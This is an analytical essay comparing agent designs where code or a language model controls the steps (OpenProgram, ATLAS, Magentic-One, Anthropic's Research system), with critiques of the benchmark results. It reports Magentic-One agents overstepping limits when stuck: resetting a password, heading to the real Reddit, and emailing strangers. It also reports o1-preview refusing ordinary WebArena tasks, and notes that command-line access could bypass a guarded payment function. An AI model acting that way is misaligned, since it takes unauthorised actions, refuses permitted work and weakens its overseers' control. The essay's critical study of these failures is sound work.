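They trace several familiar failures of agents to the same cause. An agent may announce that a bug is fixed before the check has run, or abandon a correct diagnosis because the latest test failed. Its prompt also grows with every step, since the model needs the whole history to work out where it is in the task. Written rules help only partly. Qi and colleagues describe a production agent whose instructions contain more than twenty rules, and say that agents tend to forget procedural rules, such as running a style checker before saving changes, sooner than rules about naming. To follow a procedural rule, the model has to keep track of which step it has reached.

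They also argue that small errors compound over a long task. If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then all *n* steps are correct with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. The paper gives no worked figures, but at 99% reliability per step, about 61% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs would have no errors. A better model would delay this decline but not prevent it. At 99.9% per step, the share of error-free runs would fall to 37% after about 1,000 steps.

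These figures are success rates only if no error is ever repaired. In practice, an agent that fetches a page twice only wastes some tokens, and one that skips a page may notice when it writes the report. If the model repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and about 90% of 100-step runs succeed. Qi and colleagues reply that the decision to retry is itself sampled, so retries lower the error rate without eliminating it. That is correct, and it rules out a guarantee. But we can infer little from it about how often model-run loops fail in practice, because that depends on how many errors they repair.

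The same formula applies to the work that stays with the model. The program above makes nine model calls, and if each is right 99% of the time, all nine are right in only 91% of runs. The loop guarantees that every page in the list gets a summary, but it doesn't guarantee that the summaries are correct or that the list contains the right eight pages.

Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure. They accept that brainstorming, or research with no obvious stages, may go better with a model in charge.

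### Branches, limited loops and the call tree

In OpenProgram, a call to a model looks like any other function call. The programmer writes a name, the inputs, the type of result and a description in plain language. The software turns these into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the reply into the declared type. These functions can call one another, so the order of steps is determined as the program runs. According to Qi and colleagues, their design differs in this way from LangGraph, a library in which developers declare every step and connection before the run.

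The model can influence the path in two ways. The program can ask it "which stage next?" and branch on the answer. For open-ended work, such as looking for security problems in a codebase, the program runs a loop with a step limit and the model picks each step. A bug-fixing program might use both:

```
repeat at most 20 times:
    stage = call_model("Next stage: explore, edit, test or finish?" + context)
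    if stage == "explore": explore_code(max_steps = 10)
    if stage == "edit":    edit_files()
    if stage == "test":    run_tests()
    if stage == "finish" and run_tests() == "all passed":
        return "fixed"
return "not fixed"
```

Here the model can request to finish, but the code returns "fixed" only if the tests pass. The model can't add a fifth stage or skip the final test. It does choose the order of the stages on a given run, so the paper's statement that the model "cannot alter the program's execution path" is true only of the written program, not of the route a run takes through it.

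The information each call receives depends on its place in the tree of calls. While a function is running, the model receives the full context of the chain of functions that called it, but only a short summary of any that have already finished. In a code review with one reviewer per file, for example, the parent function receives one summary per file, without the reviewers' intermediate work.

Replacing the history of each finished call with a summary can make prompts much shorter. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. A single running history grows to 100,000 tokens by the end, and the model rereads it at every turn. Fifty summaries of 50 tokens each come to 2,500. A parent's prompt still grows with the number of steps, though far more slowly, because it holds a summary of each finished child. Qi and colleagues are therefore not quite right that prompt length depends on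 how deeply the calls are nested and not on the number of steps. But later calls can't use a detail that a summary left out, even though the shell keeps the full record for debugging.

### The OSWorld result

The main evidence for the design comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, each with a script that checks the outcome. Qi and colleagues report that their agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% with a limit of 15 steps. The same model without their shell scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. They ran only their own agent and took the other scores from the public leaderboard on 2 June 2026.

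The two headline percentages cover different sets of tasks. Qi and colleagues tested three groups, while Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Sonnet's score on the whole benchmark as 72.1%. Comparing the scores for each group is fairer.

| Group of tasks | Sonnet 4.6 alone | OpenProgram's agent with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
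| Several applications at once | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, Sonnet's scores come to roughly 70%, so the mismatch slightly understates the agent's lead.

The step counts are harder to compare. *GUI Agent Harness* (Fzkuji, 2026) describes how the agent works. (Fzkuji is the online name of Zichuan Fu, one of the paper's authors.) At each step, code takes a screenshot and finds the buttons and text in it. One model call checks whether the previous action worked, another chooses the next action, and code carries it out. Most actions are a single click, scroll or piece of typing, but the `general` action gives the model a subtask and full access to the command line and files. One `general` step may do work that would take another agent many steps.

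This description also weakens the score as evidence for code control. The model picks every action and declares the task done, while the code repeats the cycle and stops it after 15 steps. Judged by the six decisions, that is close to a ReAct loop with a mandatory check in each round. The agent also remembers buttons it has seen before, and its command-line access could account for some of the gain. On Yutori's list, the same Sonnet 4.6 reached 81.5% on the whole benchmark with a different shell, Pointer Agent, which could also act by writing code, unlike Sonnet's own entry. A better shell can clearly help a lot, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement comes from controlling the order of steps.

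The results have smaller problems too. Fzkuji announced the same 93.5% score on the Chrome tasks on 23 March, two weeks before rebuilding the agent along the lines of Agentic Programming. If the paper reused that run, one of its three results predates the design it is meant to support. The result for tasks that use several applications leaves out ten of the 101 because the agent lacked the necessary logins. The OSWorld team verifies entries by running the agent itself or by examining a trusted institution's records. As of 7 August, its official results had no entry for OpenProgram's agent. By then, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on the whole benchmark with no special framework and at most 100 steps.

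### ATLAS: changing only the controller

A fair test of code control would keep everything else the same. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) comes much closer to this. Its system, ATLAS, uses a model to translate COBOL programs into Python, a modern language. COBOL dates from the middle of the last century, and many banks and government offices still depend on it, though few programmers now know it.

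Lwin and Kumar ran ATLAS in two ways, with the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. Under code control, ATLAS always applies, validates and tests the model's code in that order. If it has several methods for applying an edit, it tries them in a fixed sequence. The model writes the translation but doesn't choose tools, start retries or decide when to stop. Under model control, the model makes those choices as it goes.

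Lwin and Kumar used the NIST COBOL85 suite, a standard set of test programs that average about 1,200 lines in this study. Each program comes with tests of its output, so a script can check whether a translation behaves like the original. They repeated the runs and reported four measures. Mean accuracy is the share of tests on which the translation's output matches the original's. The success rate is the share of runs in which the translation finishes without an error and passes every test. The other two describe bad runs. For each program, they took the accuracy at the 5th percentile of its runs and the average accuracy over the worst tenth of its runs, then averaged each figure across programs.

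| Model | Controller | Mean accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 90.2% | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 91.8% | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 91.0% | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 93.7% | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 0.961 | 87.2% | 0.951 | 0.943 |
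| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 90.6% | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Lwin and Kumar conclude that code control gives comparable accuracy, better worst cases and less variation at a much lower cost, without reducing translation quality. The cost claim has the strongest support. On the most demanding groups of programs, model control often used between 1.75 and 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while code control used roughly 400,000 to 700,000. The largest saving was 3.5-fold. The dollar figures are less convincing, because a reported cost of over $140 for about two million tokens implies a surprisingly high price per token.

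The accuracy claim also holds, in the sense that the differences are tiny. Code control was ahead for all three models, by 0.002 to 0.005 on mean accuracy and by 0.003 to 0.010 on the two measures of bad runs. But Lwin and Kumar don't give the number of repeat runs or any error bars, so chance could account for some of these gaps.

The figures offer less support for the claim about variation. One way to measure variation is to subtract the worst-tenth score from the mean. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this gap is 0.013 under both controllers. With Claude, it is 0.013 under code and 0.015 under the model. Only Grok shows a larger difference, with 0.018 under code and 0.024 under the model.

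The claim about quality leaves out the success rate, which was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher under model control. Lwin and Kumar discuss this trade-off in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract or conclusion. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the share of runs that failed was nearly a third lower under model control (6.3%) than under code control (9.0%).

A controller can have more successes and a lower mean if its failures are worse. Under model control, 93.7% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs passed everything, and the mean score over all runs was 0.964. The other 6.3% must therefore have averaged (0.964 − 0.937) / 0.063, or about 0.43. The same calculation for code control gives about 0.66. For the other two models, it gives about 0.55 under model control and between 0.65 and 0.70 under code control. Code control therefore failed somewhat more often, but its failed runs scored higher on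 average.

Which controller is better depends on what happens to the failed translations. A programmer who plans to finish each translation by hand would probably prefer one that is two-thirds right. A company that runs the tests and discards anything that fails would want as many complete successes as possible, if it can afford them. It could also spend the tokens it saves under code control on second and third attempts. Lwin and Kumar didn't compare the controllers at equal cost, so it's unclear whether the extra attempts would close the gap. They may not, because a typical program's worst runs were nearly as good as its average ones, which suggests that the same few programs fail every time.

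Lwin and Kumar also report a count of passed and failed tests in which code control does slightly better. The count isn't reliable evidence, because it shows 201 failures for code control in a single group of programs but only 154 overall.

If errors in control compounded without repair, the longer and less regular runs under model control should have reached a complete translation less often. They reached it more often with all three models, presumably because the model could respond to a particular failure while the fixed sequence could not. The same freedom probably explains much of the extra cost. ATLAS therefore gives some support to Chernysh's complaint that model managers waste tokens, but much less to his complaint about their reliability. Lwin and Kumar add that translation suits code control unusually well because it has clear stages and automatic tests, and that the advantage may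 shrink where checks are weak.

In a related experiment, Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026, *CogniConsole*) ran 489 probes of one fixed model in an interactive task with several steps. They found that more structure around the model led to fewer failures and less varied output. But their definition of structure includes how the shell frames the task and what context it selects, so the shell might have helped only by giving the model clearer information, not by controlling the order of steps. The result fits the wrapper sensitivity described earlier but only weakly supports code control.

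Judged by the six decisions, OpenProgram's desktop agent is more like ATLAS under model control than ATLAS under code control.

| Decision | OpenProgram's desktop agent | ATLAS, code control | ATLAS, model control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person, or another model that calls the agent as a tool | A person | A person |
| The next step | The model, within a fixed cycle | Code | The model |
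| The instructions each reasoner gets | Templates plus results from earlier calls | Fixed prompts | The same prompts |
| Which result is accepted | A model checks each action | Code, by validation and tests | The model |
| When to stop | The model, or code after 15 steps | Code, or a person | The model, within a time limit |
| What the system is permitted to do | Code sets the list of actions, but one of them opens the command line | Code sets the tools | The same tools |

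### A branch chosen by the model's answer

Letting the model answer a question such as "which stage next?" gives it a lot of freedom. In the bug-fixing program above, three working stages over 20 rounds can follow one another in about 3.5 billion different orders. The programmer wrote every stage but never considered most of these orders. Whether the model uses this freedom to pursue an outcome depends on what information it gets between choices. Unlike the LOOKUP-or-REASON router in the first section, a model in OpenProgram automatically receives summaries of earlier calls with each new call. If `explore_code` stops finding anything useful, the model can move on to editing or testing. Over a whole run, the program then adapts toward a result in a way its author didn't script, even though each branch is ordinary code.

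The code can still impose an order that the model can't override. A payment function, for instance, can require a person's approval before it sends any money. In a ReAct loop with an unguarded payment tool, that rule would appear only in the prompt, and the model could ignore it. Enforcing the rule in code seems to me the most useful part of the design for safety, but it works only if the model has no other way to make the payment. A model with command-line access might send the request directly, bypassing the guarded function. Fzkuji's *OpenProgram* documents a built-in function, `general_action`, intended to give the model "full freedom" to complete a single task. A program that calls it is in the same position as Bernstein's scheduler while a worker is running.

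### Functions that the model writes for the shell

The other opening is self-programmed evolution, Qi and colleagues' term for letting a model write new parts of the program. The procedure starts with a function and a set of tests. If the function fails any test, a model is given the failures and proposes a replacement. The code runs the tests again and installs the replacement only if it passes all of them. From then on, the program runs the new function every time. Qi and colleagues contrast this with agents that store lessons as written notes, which the model has to reread and may not follow.

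Installing the change as code makes it durable, but a change can pass the tests and still be wrong. The procedure also requests new proposals until one passes, which gives a bad function many chances to get through. Suppose 10% of proposals are correct, 2% are wrong in a way the tests miss, and the rest fail. Then 2 of every 12 accepted functions, about 17%, are wrong, and the program will run them as reliably as the correct ones.

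Someone also has to supply the tests. The benchmark supplied them in ATLAS, but *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent in real use may receive only a task prompt, with no signal to verify its work. If the model writes both the function and the tests, the model largely determines what the program will accept, even though code runs the final check.

OpenProgram has moved away from the published procedure. In the April documentation, Fzkuji describes a `fix` function that generates and verifies code in a loop, with a default limit of five rounds. By version 0.5.0, Fzkuji's *OpenProgram* (2026) has no dedicated function for this. The agent writes and repairs functions with ordinary file-editing tools, and a skill (a file of written instructions for the model) tells it how to test and validate them. Fzkuji had warned in the April documentation that skills and prompts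 "are suggestions, not guarantees". A model following a skill will often run the tests, but the program no longer requires it to.

Such functions are the awkward case from the first section. They are control code that runs outside the model, but no person wrote them. GitHub Next's *Agent Functions* proposes that agents build their work from typed functions kept in shared registries, together with small virtual machines. If models wrote some of those functions, a faulty one accepted in one project could control steps in many others.

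Code has an advantage over a change to a model's weights because a person can read it, compare it with the previous version and remove it. The procedure in *LLM-as-Code* has no step for this human review. A developer could add one by having the program hold each new function until a person approves it, and by storing the tests and the approval rule where the model can't edit them.

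## Magentic-One: a language model that plans and tracks progress

Chernysh replaced a model manager with code, and Qi and colleagues want code to run each worker's inner loop as well. Microsoft Research took the opposite approach in *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), where a language model called the Orchestrator plans the work, directs four other agents and judges whether they are making progress. The models used in the paper are now old, but Microsoft still ships the design.

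The four agents divide the work by tool. WebSurfer operates a web browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no model, runs those programs and other commands. The Orchestrator can't act on a web page directly. It sends WebSurfer a request in ordinary language, and WebSurfer turns it into a single action, such as a click, and returns a screenshot and a description.

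### Two loops and two ledgers

The Orchestrator writes two structured notes, called ledgers, and later reads them back. The outer loop maintains the task ledger. When a task arrives, the model lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. The guesses let the model use what it remembers from training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then reads a description of each agent and writes a step-by-step plan. The plan is a hint that neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow.

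The inner loop maintains the progress ledger. In every round the Orchestrator answers five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what to tell that agent. In outline:

```
ledger = call_model("List facts and guesses, then plan: " + task)
stalls = 0
repeat until the time or attempts run out:
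    done, looping, progress, agent, instruction = call_model(five questions)
    if done: stop repeating
    if looping or not progress: stalls = stalls + 1
    if stalls > 2:
        ledger = call_model("What went wrong? Revise the facts and the plan.")
        clear every agent's context
        stalls = 0
    else:
        run(agent, instruction)
return call_model("Give the answer, or your best guess.")
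```

The limit of two stalls comes from the original experiments. It lets the team recover from small errors before the Orchestrator has to make a new plan. Code counts the stalls, but only those the model reports. If the Orchestrator reports progress while the team keeps repeating the same steps, the code never triggers a new plan.

### One task through both loops

GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, includes a question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The run below for that question is invented but follows Magentic-One's design.

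The Orchestrator starts by filling in the task ledger. It records one fact given in the question, that the answer should be two city names in alphabetical order. It lists the birthplaces and their coordinates as facts to look up, and the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces as facts to work out. Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born, is listed as a guess for the westernmost. The plan is for WebSurfer to find the birthplaces, Coder to write a program that compares them, and ComputerTerminal to run it.

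In the first round, the Orchestrator tells WebSurfer to search for a list of birthplaces. WebSurfer opens a page whose table doesn't load. The Orchestrator records no progress and asks WebSurfer to scroll down, then to reload the page. After the third round without progress, the count passes two and control returns to the outer loop. The Orchestrator notes that the page is unusable and writes a new plan, in which Coder downloads the list from another source. The code clears every agent's context, so WebSurfer has no record of the broken page unless the Orchestrator mentions it.

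The new program returns Honolulu and Quincy, Massachusetts. John Adams was born in a part of Braintree that now belongs to Quincy, so sources may give either name. No code checks the result. The Orchestrator can send WebSurfer to check it, or it can declare the request satisfied and answer.

### What the model decides

| Decision | Who makes it | What the code fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person | Nothing |
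| The next step | The Orchestrator | A new plan once the stall count passes two |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | The Orchestrator | Each agent's standing prompt |
| Which result is accepted | The Orchestrator | Nothing |
| When to stop | The Orchestrator | A limit on time or attempts |
| What the system is permitted to do | The developers, in advance | The team, its tools and a sealed container |

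This is the same division as in the ReAct loop of the first section, but the Orchestrator directs other models instead of only tools. It can't add to its team, unlike the lead agent in Anthropic's Research system, which creates its own subagents.

Fourney and colleagues removed agents in turn to measure how much each contributed, and the experiment also gives some evidence on whether the Orchestrator adapts toward a result. In several cases, the remaining team compensated for the loss. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, the team had FileSurfer read a program and predict its output. Without FileSurfer, it looked for an online PDF viewer. Nobody had written a rule for either case, so the behavior roughly meets the test from *Discovering Agents*.

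The adaptation was unreliable, though. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the problems in the logs. The most common problem it found was agents repeating something that wasn't working, such as the same failed search with the same words. The next most common was finishing without checking the result. Both are failures of the progress ledger's questions about loops and completion, which the orchestrator answers every round.

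### Results in 2024

Fourney and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. GAIA and AssistantBench consist of questions that require research on the live web, and WebArena consists of tasks on copies of websites. They used GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, for GAIA and AssistantBench, and GPT-4o alone for WebArena.

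| Benchmark | Magentic-One | Best other system listed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92% |
| AssistantBench | 27.7% | 26.4% | not reported |
| WebArena | 32.8% | 57.1% | 78.2% |

The differences between Magentic-One and the best systems on GAIA and AssistantBench could be due to chance. On WebArena, two systems did significantly better than Magentic-One, so the abstract's claim that it matches the best systems on all three benchmarks is overstated. A typical task took dozens of model calls and could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars.

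The Magentic-One paper also tested a simpler Orchestrator that only chose which agent should speak next. Performance on GAIA's public questions fell by 31%. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of the ledgers, but the simpler version also lacked a plan, loop detection and written instructions for the agents, so the drop could come from any of these. Removing a single worker lowered performance by between 21% and 39%, so the full Orchestrator mattered about as much as any one worker.

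### Unrequested actions when the team was stuck

During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In other runs, the agents noticed that a test forum was not the real Reddit and started navigating to the real one, until a network block stopped them. In a few cases they tried to get help from people, for example by emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a human observer stepped in.

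Fourney and colleagues attribute all this to "the agents" without separating the Orchestrator from the workers, but the design suggests that the Orchestrator is the likelier source of the more worrying actions. A password reset takes several requests, and the Orchestrator writes every request. The Orchestrator is also responsible for changes of plan, such as moving to a different website or asking strangers for help. The agents accepted a website's terms too, but WebSurfer could have done that on its own initiative because it takes one click.

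The stall rule probably contributed, because it prompts the model to think of something different whenever the team is stuck, without suggesting a particular action. None of the five questions lets the Orchestrator report that it can't do the task properly and needs the user. Clearing the agents' contexts may also have led them to repeat attempts that had already failed. Land's puzzle solver also retried failed calls, but its code could only repeat the same call, which led to a larger bill. A model can instead try something its developers never considered.

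None of the experiments separates these causes. The test with the simple orchestrator counted correct answers, not unrequested actions. A better test would recreate the broken login and run the agents with the stall rule, without it, and with an added option to give up. The attempts to recruit people stopped once the developers told the agents not to make them, which suggests that the loop doesn't make such actions inevitable, but also that only a prompt prevented them where no tool restriction applied.

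### Human review in Magentic-UI and Agent Framework

Fourney and colleagues recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible and having them pause before actions that are hard to undo. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype on the same architecture that does much of this. The Orchestrator proposes a plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. The user can edit the steps, interrupt at any time or take over the browser. The user also has to approve any new plan the Orchestrator proposes later.

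The user is also a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can ask the user for help when it is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues prompted it to do its best with the other agents first. They chose that wording after informal trials, because they had no good measure of when an interruption is worthwhile.

A separate component checks each action before it runs. Developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might buy something, so a second model judges whether to ask the user. WebSurfer also needs permission to leave a list of approved websites. These checks protect the user better than approval of the plan does, because they also cover actions the plan didn't mention. But for actions labelled "possibly" irreversible, which include every click, the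 protection depends on the second model's judgement.

Microsoft has since included the design in Agent Framework, its software kit for developers. According to the company's post *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (8 July 2026), the pattern is now stable in both of the kit's programming languages, Python and .NET. Developers choose the agents and set limits on rounds, stalls and fresh starts (ten, three and two in the post's example). The language model acts as manager and decides everything "between the goal and the answer."

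Microsoft's documentation says that the standard manager uses the prompts from the original paper, and warns that nobody has tested how well the pattern works with other teams of agents. A person can review the plan, and this review is on by default in .NET but off in Python. A developer who moves a system from .NET to Python and keeps the defaults turns off human review without choosing to. The reviewer sees each new plan, the latest progress ledger and a flag if the plan changed because of a stall.

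A person reviews the plan after Magentic-One gets stuck and before it tries something new, which is the point where it went wrong. This review still depends on the model to report that it is stuck. In the original design, the plan was only a hint. If that is still true, the manager can send an agent an instruction that no reviewer has seen, even after the plan is approved.

### Whether the role changes the model

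The unrequested actions could have come from the model, the loop around it, or the role of being in charge. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether that role matters. In each of 365 runs, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played different characters. In some runs, one copy was the known leader. In others, one was a hidden orchestrator whose edited messages reached the rest as "Team policy has been updated". The remaining groups had no leader. Half of the conditions added a long set of ethical instructions to every prompt.

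In 180 of the runs, the groups discussed a scenario in which an automated facility made increasingly coercive demands of its residents. Each agent could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or write a private monologue. Fukui combined three measurements into a "dissociation index":

*DI* = *z*(share of private monologue) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations a measurement lies above or below the average, which puts all the measurements on a common scale. With the ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 under a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 under a visible leader. The standardised difference was *g* = 0.975, or nearly one standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.55.

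In the other 185 runs, the groups reviewed a software specification, and 125 of these specifications contained three planted errors. Every group found at least one error. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts a model's internal state in a way that tests of its output can't detect.

The data don't support that conclusion well. The hidden orchestrator's prompt included the line "Your statements are not directly visible to members", which is a good reason to speak less in public. It used private monologue for 44% of its actions, compared with 22% for a visible leader. Its workers also used private monologue more, 11% compared with 5%. If all the agents acted equally often, the orchestrator accounts for about half of the group's increase. The workers' increase is more interesting, but they had received anonymous policy updates in a story about an automated system issuing orders,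 and they may have been reacting to those messages rather than to a hidden power structure.

The index is hard to interpret. Protective language raises it, yet the paper's title describes a loss of protective behaviour as a danger. Fukui acknowledges that no systematic human check has confirmed that the keyword measures capture what they are supposed to, and that "internal states" refers to these measures, not clinical conditions.

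The perfect detection score is weak evidence too. Fukui scored detection by keywords, and all 60 reviews of error-free specifications also contained some of them, though fewer. The index and the detection score come from different tasks, so no run was shown to have both a high index and good output. Fukui registered the study on 15 March, a day after collecting the data for the first task, although the hypotheses and analysis plan came before the analysis.

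The experiment's biggest limitation for this subject is that the hidden orchestrator edited messages at scripted turns but didn't choose who acted next or when to stop. The experiment shows that a model talks differently when told it is invisible, but it provides little evidence about a model with the powers of Magentic-One's Orchestrator.

### Different models in the same role

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* that the choice of model matters. They kept a team of seven worker agents fixed, changed only the model that directed them, and gave each orchestrator 679 tasks with a limit of 20 steps. To score the steps as well as the final answer, they built the tasks backwards from known answers, with a checkpoint at each stage. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the spread in their scores is still informative.

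| Orchestrator | Tasks completed | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 31.6% |

With the same workers, the best orchestrator completed about six times as many tasks as the worst. GPT-5 did much worse than the older GPT-4.1, so the ranking doesn't follow general ability. Claude got the most steps right but completed fewer tasks than Gemini, so choosing good steps and completing a task seem to be partly separate skills.

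In a separate analysis of four kinds of multi-agent system, Zhu and colleagues blame the workers for only 32.4% of failures and the orchestrator for most of the rest. But an orchestrator's difficulties can start with its workers. They tracked its uncertainty about which worker to choose using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of choosing worker *i*. If the choice is certain, *H* is 0, and if all seven workers are equally likely, it is about 2.8 bits. They fitted the way this changes over a task with a curve that combines a fading oscillation, for the search for a solution, and a slow rise, for the growing context:

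*H*(*t*) = *A*e<sup>−γ*t*</sup> sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*<sub>0</sub>

The curve has six adjustable numbers and the main analysis covers six steps, so a close fit proves little about the mechanism. A more useful result is that the size of the oscillation, *A*, fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty apparently came from what the workers had sent it.

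Zhu and colleagues also describe a "reasoning trap", in which models that reason at length do badly as orchestrators because their reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. Setting GPT-5 to think less cut its token use by about 69% and raised its share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. This is a fair comparison within one model, but long reasoning explains only part of GPT-5's poor result, since GPT-4.1 still did better. Gemini-2.5-Pro also reasons before it answers, yet it came first.

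Magentic-One suggests the opposite. When Fourney and colleagues used o1-preview for the outer loop and Coder and GPT-4o for the rest, the GAIA score rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The margins of error overlap, and some of the gain may come from the change to Coder. Still, both results would make sense if long reasoning helps the model write an occasional plan but hinders a choice it makes every round.

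The same change of model also affected which tasks the system refused. On WebArena, o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on a site for managing software projects, including a request to create a group with three named members. Fourney and colleagues therefore left the combination that used o1-preview out of their WebArena results. The shell and its permissions were the same for both models, so a developer who swaps the model behind an orchestrator may change which tasks the system refuses without changing the shell's rules.

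## Anthropic's Research system: a lead agent that creates subagents

Magentic-One's Orchestrator can use only the four agents its developers gave it, whereas the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature creates new agents when it needs them and writes the task for each. Research answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design and several of its early mistakes. Anthropic classifies the basic orchestrator-workers pattern as a workflow, but this lead agent also decides how often to repeat the pattern, so it meets the company's definition of an agent.

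### From one question to several searches

When a question arrives, the lead thinks about how to approach it and saves a plan to external memory. It needs the saved copy because the shell truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a different part of the question. Each subagent is a model in its own loop with its own context. It searches, judges what it found, refines the next search and sends back its findings. The lead reads these and either starts more subagents, changes its strategy or finishes. In outline:

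```
plan = lead("Think about how to research this: " + question)
save(plan)
findings = []
repeat:
    tasks = lead("Write a task for each subagent." + plan + findings)
    findings.add(run in parallel: subagent(task) for each task)
    if lead("Is this enough?" + findings): stop repeating
report = lead("Write the report." + findings)
return citation_agent(report, findings)
```

The real lead agent makes these choices through tool calls in one continuous loop. The citation agent is another model, which works out where the report needs citations and which source each one should cite. The outline has no limit on tasks or rounds because Anthropic doesn't describe one.

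The lead waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing, so it can't redirect one that has misunderstood its task, and one slow search can hold up the entire system. Anthropic suggests letting subagents save long outputs to files and send back only a reference. This keeps details from getting lost in retelling, but the lead may then pass on material it hasn't read.

### The 90.2% improvement

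On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

Both models are now several generations old, and the figure was hard to interpret even in 2025. Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the number of questions, so the improvement could be from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic's later guide *Building multi-agent systems* says a team uses three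 to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

Those extra tokens may account for much of the improvement. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, since several agents with separate contexts can use more tokens than fit in one agent's context. That may be right, but the post doesn't report a better comparison, which would be a single agent with four times the token budget.

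### Limits in prompts and limits in code

Early versions of the lead started 50 subagents for simple questions. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others distracted one another with constant updates. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. When the lead asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", two subagents both investigated supply chains in 2025, while another looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021.

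Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting prompts. It told the lead to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules about effort, under which a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might take more than ten subagents. The lead can still ignore these rules, and Anthropic's description mentions nothing that would stop it from getting 50 subagents if it asked for them again.

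| Decision | Who makes it | Guidance in the prompt | Enforced by the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person | None needed | Nothing |
| The next step | The lead | Start with broad searches; match effort to the question | Waiting for each batch; a citation step at the end |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | The lead | What a task description should contain | Nothing described |
| Which result is accepted | The lead | Prefer authoritative sources to pages built for search engines | Nothing described |
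| When to stop | The lead, and each subagent for its own search | Suggested numbers of tool calls | No cap described |
| What the system is permitted to do | The developers and the user | Which tools suit which purpose | The list of available tools |

The shell also retries failed operations and saves checkpoints. These features keep a run going but don't restrain it. Anthropic mentions "explicit guardrails" against agents getting out of control, but doesn't say whether they are in prompts or in code.

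A model wrote some of the guidance. Anthropic had an agent try out faulty tools and rewrite their descriptions, and later agents using the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

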